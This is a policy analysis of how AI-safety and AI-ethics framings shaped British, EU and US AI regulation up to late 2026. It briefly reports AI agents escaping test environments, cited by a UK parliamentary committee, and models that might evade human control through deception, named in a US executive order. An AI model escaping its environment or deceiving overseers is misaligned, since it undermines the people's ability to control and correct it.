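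Rijo reports that members also recommended a ban on developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, that risked very serious harm, including by having "the capacity to evade effective human control". AI ethics researchers seldom ask for such a ban. The wording leaves it unclear whether members would ban all superintelligence or only the kind that might escape control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' own announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives manipulation and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to ban but leaves out superintelligence.

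The recommendation could have come from several people. Alton wrote in October 2025 that he had quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats in connection with the inquiry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) for the late afternoon of 17 December records that Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Swayne treated superintelligence as a question about the right to life and asked the witnesses how worried they were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and told the committee that governments should ban developing superintelligence in the regions they control. Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work and education, said four or five but urged members to listen to "the 11s" as well.

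Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, did not attend that session, but he needed little persuading. He already supported ControlAI and introduced its bill to ban superintelligence in the same month as the report. The summer's incidents also made a ban easier to recommend. Yampolskiy's testimony may have helped, but it is only one of four plausible causes.

Members added the ban to a long list of measures against present harms, and nothing suggests that they dropped any of those measures to make room for it. Their report is evidence against the idea that one framing must displace the other, although a committee, unlike a government, doesn't have to choose among the measures it recommends.

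### Britain since October 2026

On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover. About a week later, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will no longer have to rely entirely on companies' goodwill.

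A second parliamentary committee then asked for an AI law, this time mainly about frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the rules and cited AI agents that had escaped from test environments. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, and former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from speaking out.

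| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Discrimination, privacy, lack of remedy | Loss of control, cyberattacks, misuse |
| Systems covered | All AI, with more duties for riskier systems | Mainly frontier AI |
| Who would enforce the law | One independent AI regulator | A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute |
| Strongest powers | Bans, and approval before use | Pausing training, stopping a release, suspending a service |

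The two committees started from different harms but proposed similar measures. Each wanted duties for the companies that build AI systems and a regulator that could act before a system reached the public. MPs on the business committee also asked for a framework of digital rights. One law could include most of what both committees wanted, though a regulator with a limited budget would still have to decide whether to hire experts on bias or on loss of control.

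On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, says the compact should guarantee human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The announcement included £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but no frontier AI bill.

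Burnham had not seemed very interested in AI when he took office in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times calling it a "largely peripheral" issue for him, and reports another commentator's view that two things changed his mind. One was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers, while his office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this. The other was a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, without being certain, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it.

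Expert framing probably influenced Burnham most through an institution that safety researchers had helped build three years earlier. His government had already rejected parliamentarians' September request for a ban on superintelligence. A warning from his own officials is harder to refuse than one from a campaign. But the letter arrived with an attack on a department that pays benefits, and a prime minister would have had to respond to that even if nobody had mentioned self-improving AI.

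### The EU's 52 experts

In 2018, before the public quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry to advise it. They published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019 and also made recommendations on policy and investment. Belfield counts this among the AI community's successes because Margrethe Vestager, then a senior commissioner, strongly indicated that future EU law would build on their work.

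Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the experts, was much less satisfied. He wrote in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that the group had only four ethicists and that industry dominated it. He and a colleague had drafted a list of things Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. He said other members had insisted on removing the term "red lines", and he called the result ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to delay regulation.

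Metzinger's list included concerns of both ethics and safety researchers, and he blamed industry for weakening it. He was a disappointed participant, but his account fits the published guidelines, which describe the uses on his list as "critical concerns" instead of forbidding them. The AI Act later banned social scoring, but it exempts military systems and does not forbid AI that might escape human control.

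### How the AI Act acquired two sets of duties

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on European product safety law, in which legislators set requirements for a type of product and manufacturers must show that their products meet them before selling them. The Commission applied this approach to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers, policing, and controlling machinery or medical devices. It also proposed banning a few uses.

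Organisations concerned with fundamental rights thought the draft AI Act was too much like product certification. In November 2021, more than 100 of them, including European Digital Rights, asked for wider bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and for a requirement that anyone deploying an AI system first assess how it would affect people's rights. The final Act requires public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score customers, to carry out these assessments, but it leaves the police several exceptions to the limits on facial recognition.

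The original proposal sorted AI by use, which left a gap for general-purpose models because they have no single use. Safety researchers noticed this early. The Future of Life Institute argued from 2021 that the law should cover such models, and national governments had begun to add them to the draft before ChatGPT came out. In April 2023, weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, Timnit Gebru and leaders of the AI Now Institute also argued against exempting general-purpose models, though their worries were biased data and large companies passing responsibility to their customers.

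In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models, after lobbying by European developers such as France's Mistral. Under a compromise negotiators reached the following month, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

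The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its introductory text lists loss of control, biological weapons and discrimination as examples. Expert framing explains the Act's duties on general-purpose models fairly well, because researchers from both camps had asked for such rules while influential companies and three of the largest member states resisted them. ChatGPT's popularity made the subject urgent, and the European elections of June 2024 gave negotiators a deadline. Industry pressure best explains why the strictest duties cover so few models.

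### Why only one set of duties slipped

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied first, from February 2025, so some of the ethics researchers' demands took effect before any of the rules on general-purpose models. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
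|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Good data, human oversight, risk management, record-keeping | Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Original start | August 2026; August 2027 for AI in regulated products | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Current start | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Unchanged |

A company that uses AI to reject job applicants therefore has 16 more months before these duties apply, while the Commission can already fine the developer of a frontier model. Until then, European data protection and equality law still protects applicants. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the human rights committee that British companies with customers in the EU have to follow the same timetable.

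The companies' own requests are a reason to doubt that the safety researchers' framing won and the ethics researchers' framing lost. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay both sets of duties for two years, but they got a delay for only one. Industry pressure can explain why the Commission was willing to postpone something, but not, by itself, why it chose that set.

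Administrative delay better explains why the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models fared differently. Companies were supposed to prove that high-risk systems complied by following detailed technical standards, which the standards bodies had not finished. Wong told the committee in December 2025 that organisations were worried about missing standards and guidance, and about uncertainty over how national authorities would work. The rules for general-purpose models needed much less preparation. They affect a handful of developers, the Commission enforces them itself, and independent experts, including Bengio, had finished a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Birtwistle told the committee that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to the code.

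Framing may still have had an indirect effect. The code's drafters named four severe risks, including loss of control, and could rely on tests that laboratories and government institutes had already developed. Writing a standard for fair hiring software is harder, because employers, unions and engineers in 27 countries have to agree on what fairness requires. Safety researchers had the advantage that their problem was narrower and involved fewer companies.

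## What each framing obtained in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so neither AI safety nor AI ethics researchers have obtained a federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Ethics researchers helped the White House write a 2022 guide to civil rights and AI, and a 2023 executive order gave both groups part of what they wanted. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration has since treated AI mainly as a race against China. Most binding rules on AI now come from the states.

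### The Blueprint and the 2023 order

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Alondra Nelson led the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, computer scientists who study fairness in algorithms, had both joined the office from universities. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described a year of consultation with hundreds of people, from school students to chief executives, and announced five protections:

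- safe and effective systems;
- freedom from discrimination by algorithms;
- data privacy;
- notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of its effect;
- access to a human decision-maker, where appropriate.

Their examples were harms that had already happened, such as the arrest of innocent fathers because of facial recognition. But the first protection in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022, available from Digital Policy Alert) also overlaps with what safety researchers were demanding a few months later. It calls for testing before deployment and accepts that the right result may be not to deploy a system. Compliance was voluntary, and a legal commentary on JD Supra pointed out that it would remain so unless the protections became laws or regulations.

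President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined the two agendas. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains eight principles. One deals with civil rights, mentions the Blueprint as a step to build on, and names hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination. Another opposes undue surveillance of workers. Biden also told agencies to give landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors guidance on avoiding discrimination.

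His instructions on large models had more force. He used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help amateurs obtain biological weapons.

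Safety researchers therefore got the order's main new duty for AI developers, though more of its text addressed ethics researchers' concerns. The civil rights sections mostly covered how agencies should apply existing law. But the new duty only required developers to report information, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

### The licensing proposal

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed going further in September 2023. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Licensing general-purpose models answered safety researchers' concerns, while licensing models for high-risk uses answered those of ethics researchers. The rest of the framework was similarly mixed.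 It would let people sue over breaches of privacy and civil rights, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) also lists export controls to keep AI technology from hostile countries.

The idea also had support outside the AI companies. In June 2023 the executive director of Georgetown University's CSET told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

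Licences could entrench the largest companies, as Deborah Raji feared, because much of a licence's cost is the same for applicants of any size. If an application cost a hypothetical $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the regulator, which may then write requirements that suit those companies.

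Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would spare start-ups, but this applies to only half of the senators' proposal. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many can build facial recognition software, and ethics researchers would want a regulator to check it. Later bills mostly dealt with the objection by covering only very large models. A 2026 Utah bill, for example, put its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year.

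Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the licensing proposal, and in 2025 he and Hawley introduced a bill under which developers would instead provide information about their systems. In 2026 Trump stated in an executive order that his new scheme for testing models did not authorise compulsory licensing.

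The proposal lapsed, but other people now make the same objection. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a competitive "moat". Raji had raised this danger while asking for other kinds of regulation, whereas Ferguson emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

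### Competition with China

In the third framing, AI is a contest between countries, and the main danger is that America will lose it. Leach, who calls this belief AI nationalism, found it among witnesses and senators at the hearings of 2023 and 2024, but it already had an official source. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and whose members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the country was not ready to compete in AI and asked for tens of billions of dollars for research and chips. They also devoted a chapter to privacy and civil rights and another to whether people could justifiably trust AI systems, so at that point people could want to beat China without opposing regulation.

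Trump revoked Biden's AI order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His stated reasons, in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), were general complaints about the previous administration's "radical practices", including its diversity policies. Three days later he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the AI order, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. This time the justification was that Biden's AI requirements would stifle companies and threaten "American technological leadership", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025).

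Safety researchers lost the reporting duty on the same day that ethics researchers lost the civil rights instructions. Ethics researchers suffered a further loss in July 2025, when an order stopped federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That order came from a separate dispute about diversity policies, not from competition with China, and much of AI ethics research was an obvious target in that dispute.

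Vice President J. D. Vance presented the new approach to other governments at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also used the objection to licences, saying that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether those rules would benefit the public or the company.

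On 21 May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership". The Republican majority's staff had prepared a memo with three questions: how far state laws were undermining American competitiveness, what Congress could learn from the EU's AI Act as a "cautionary tale", and what the country risked if China deployed AI faster. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* lists the questions, none of which was about whether AI had hurt anyone.

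Three of the four witnesses came from the US Chamber of Commerce, an investment firm and the free-market R Street Institute. R Street's Adam Thierer argued that companies were under pressure from both European and state rules, and asked for a moratorium on state regulation. Democrats chose the fourth witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Her side argued that states were the only protection against abuses by large technology companies while Congress did nothing. None of the witnesses came from AI safety research. Republicans on the parent committee had already attached a ten-year moratorium to a tax and spending bill, so the hearing seems to have been meant more to defend that decision than to gather information.

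Competition with China can also be a reason for stricter rules, especially on exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties want to tighten the limits. An administration that cared only about staying ahead of China would probably not have approved those sales, so the interests of American companies explain part of its policy better than competition with China does.

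### Attempts to override state laws

The moratorium was the first of several attempts to override (or "preempt") state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and the same outlet's profile of a privacy group, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), record most of them:

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
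|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in a tax and spending bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states over their AI laws and withhold some broadband money | A Justice Department lawsuit in Colorado |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, a House draft | 203 state lawmakers objected, and the sponsors introduced another bill |
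| July 2026 | An FTC proposal to declare that federal law can override laws like Colorado's | Public comments, with critics disputing the FTC's authority |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states adding certain duties for AI developers | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it suggests. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But it could not have relied on Democratic votes to pass, and some Republicans disliked it too, partly because they wanted states to be free to protect children online.

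Industry's argument is mainly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a panel in December 2026 that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His example, reported in Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

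The administration has also pressured states. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

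The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such duties are the safety researchers' main achievements in the states. Rules for businesses that use AI, such as employers and landlords, would mostly survive. Civil rights groups worry most about losing these rules.

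### The White House accord

The administration had already moved back towards testing frontier models before the break-in of July 2026. In June Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which the National Security Agency decides when a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to need special handling. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

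Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called parts of the order a "rehash" of Biden's. Both orders sought to have the government examine powerful models, but Biden's made reporting compulsory, and its definition of a dangerous model included biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

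After the summer's incidents and the public warnings of early September, legislators proposed everything from a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence. Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

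1. Controls during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the other checks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures. The signatories disagreed about its purpose. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

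The accord probably took this form because it fits what Trump already wanted. He had said he would not slow the industry, and the companies had offered some of these checks before he invited them. A statute would also have needed 60 votes in a Senate whose members could not agree on which dangers to cover. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, but he followed them with compulsory reporting within weeks. Under Trump's accord, turning the promises into law might make sense "over time".

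Together, the federal documents since 2022 show a narrowing range of harms:

| Document | Discrimination, privacy and work | Severe risks | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, 2022 | The main subject | Testing for unsafe systems in general | Nothing |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Instructions to agencies | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Report on large models, until January 2025 |
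| Trump's order, June 2026 | Nothing | Cyberattacks | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing in the four layers | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that break into systems | Nothing enforceable |

The later documents cover some of the safety researchers' concerns and none of the ethics researchers'. But they are poor evidence that warnings about catastrophe displaced civil rights, because Trump had removed the civil rights provisions more than a year before the incidents of 2026. Safety researchers also did not get the binding rules that most of them wanted.

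The administration followed up on the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. They met the signatories on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

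Existing law may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. The FTC is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices and can compel testimony. Private plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, which could expose them to more such suits. A statute could give them clearer legal protection than the accord, which is a promise to the president.

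### State laws

Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026, over the CCIA's request for a veto, but the measures below have mattered most to the argument between the two communities:

| Measure | Harm addressed | Main backers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Discrimination by automated systems | Democratic legislators, including Manny Rutinel | Colorado repealed it before it took effect |
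| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated decisions that people cannot understand or challenge | A working group convened by the governor | Starts in January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | Senator Scott Wiener, the youth group Encode, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic | In force since January 2026 |
| California employment regulations (2025) | Discrimination by hiring and management software | The state's Civil Rights Council | In force since October 2025 |
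| California SB 7 (2025) | Discipline and dismissal by software | Labour unions | The governor vetoed it in October 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Severe harm from frontier AI | Alex Bores, Senator Andrew Gounardes, safety researchers including Yoshua Bengio | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Severe harm from frontier AI, through safety audits | The Democratic-led legislature | Now law |

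The frontier AI laws have survived better than Colorado's discrimination law, which has been replaced. The Colorado law was the first comprehensive state AI statute and the closest any state came to the ethics researchers' programme. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects every year. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement drops both duties and the duty to report discrimination to the state within 90 days.

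Under the new law, a business must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about their job, home, loan, insurance, healthcare, education or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. They can then correct wrong personal data and, if commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

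These rights resemble notice with an explanation and access to a human, two of the Blueprint's five protections. Colorado gave up prevention. An applicant can find out that software helped to reject her, but the employer no longer has to check beforehand whether the software rejects women more often than men. Older laws against discrimination still apply, but she would struggle to use them without evidence about other applicants, which the explanation does not have to include.

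Federal pressure probably wasn't the main reason for the retreat. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the beginning. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that he asked legislators to revisit the law before he signed it in 2024, and that he convened his working group in autumn 2025, before Trump's order on state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the original law, which may have made the legislature hurry, and Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. A court order that both sides requested now temporarily stops the attorney general from enforcing the new law.

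The number of businesses affected is a more likely reason, as it was for the delays in Europe. California's frontier law puts its heaviest duties on the handful of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's first law covered employers, landlords, banks and insurers across the state, who had good reason to complain to their legislators and still do. In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, while EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer and children's groups in asking for stronger rules.

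### Measures that both communities supported

Safety groups, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, opposed the ten-year moratorium, as did ethics groups, including the AI Now Institute and many civil rights organisations. The two sides wanted to protect different laws, but the moratorium would have blocked both kinds. Neither side had to give anything up to oppose it, so their agreement is easier to understand than cooperation on a new law would be.

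California's SB 53 is a better example of cooperation. Encode sponsored it with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The law requires safety plans for frontier models, protects whistleblowers, and includes a plan for public computing power. The computing plan addresses a complaint about concentrated corporate power that ethics researchers have made since 2023. But developers must plan only for catastrophic risks, so SB 53 does little about biased software.

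The two communities also ask for many of the same tools, including testing before release, independent audits and incident reports. Whether one law can satisfy both depends on what it requires auditors to look for. An audit for loss of control will not reveal that a model ranks job applicants unfairly. Biden's order avoided this problem by defining adversarial testing as a search for flaws in general and giving discriminatory outputs as one example.

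The next test of their alliance is Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making federal rules a floor, so that states could keep any law that protects people more. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety while Washington deals with catastrophic risks. A floor could satisfy both men, but it would preserve much of the variation between states that industry wants to end. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted her changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but she will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could still veto it.
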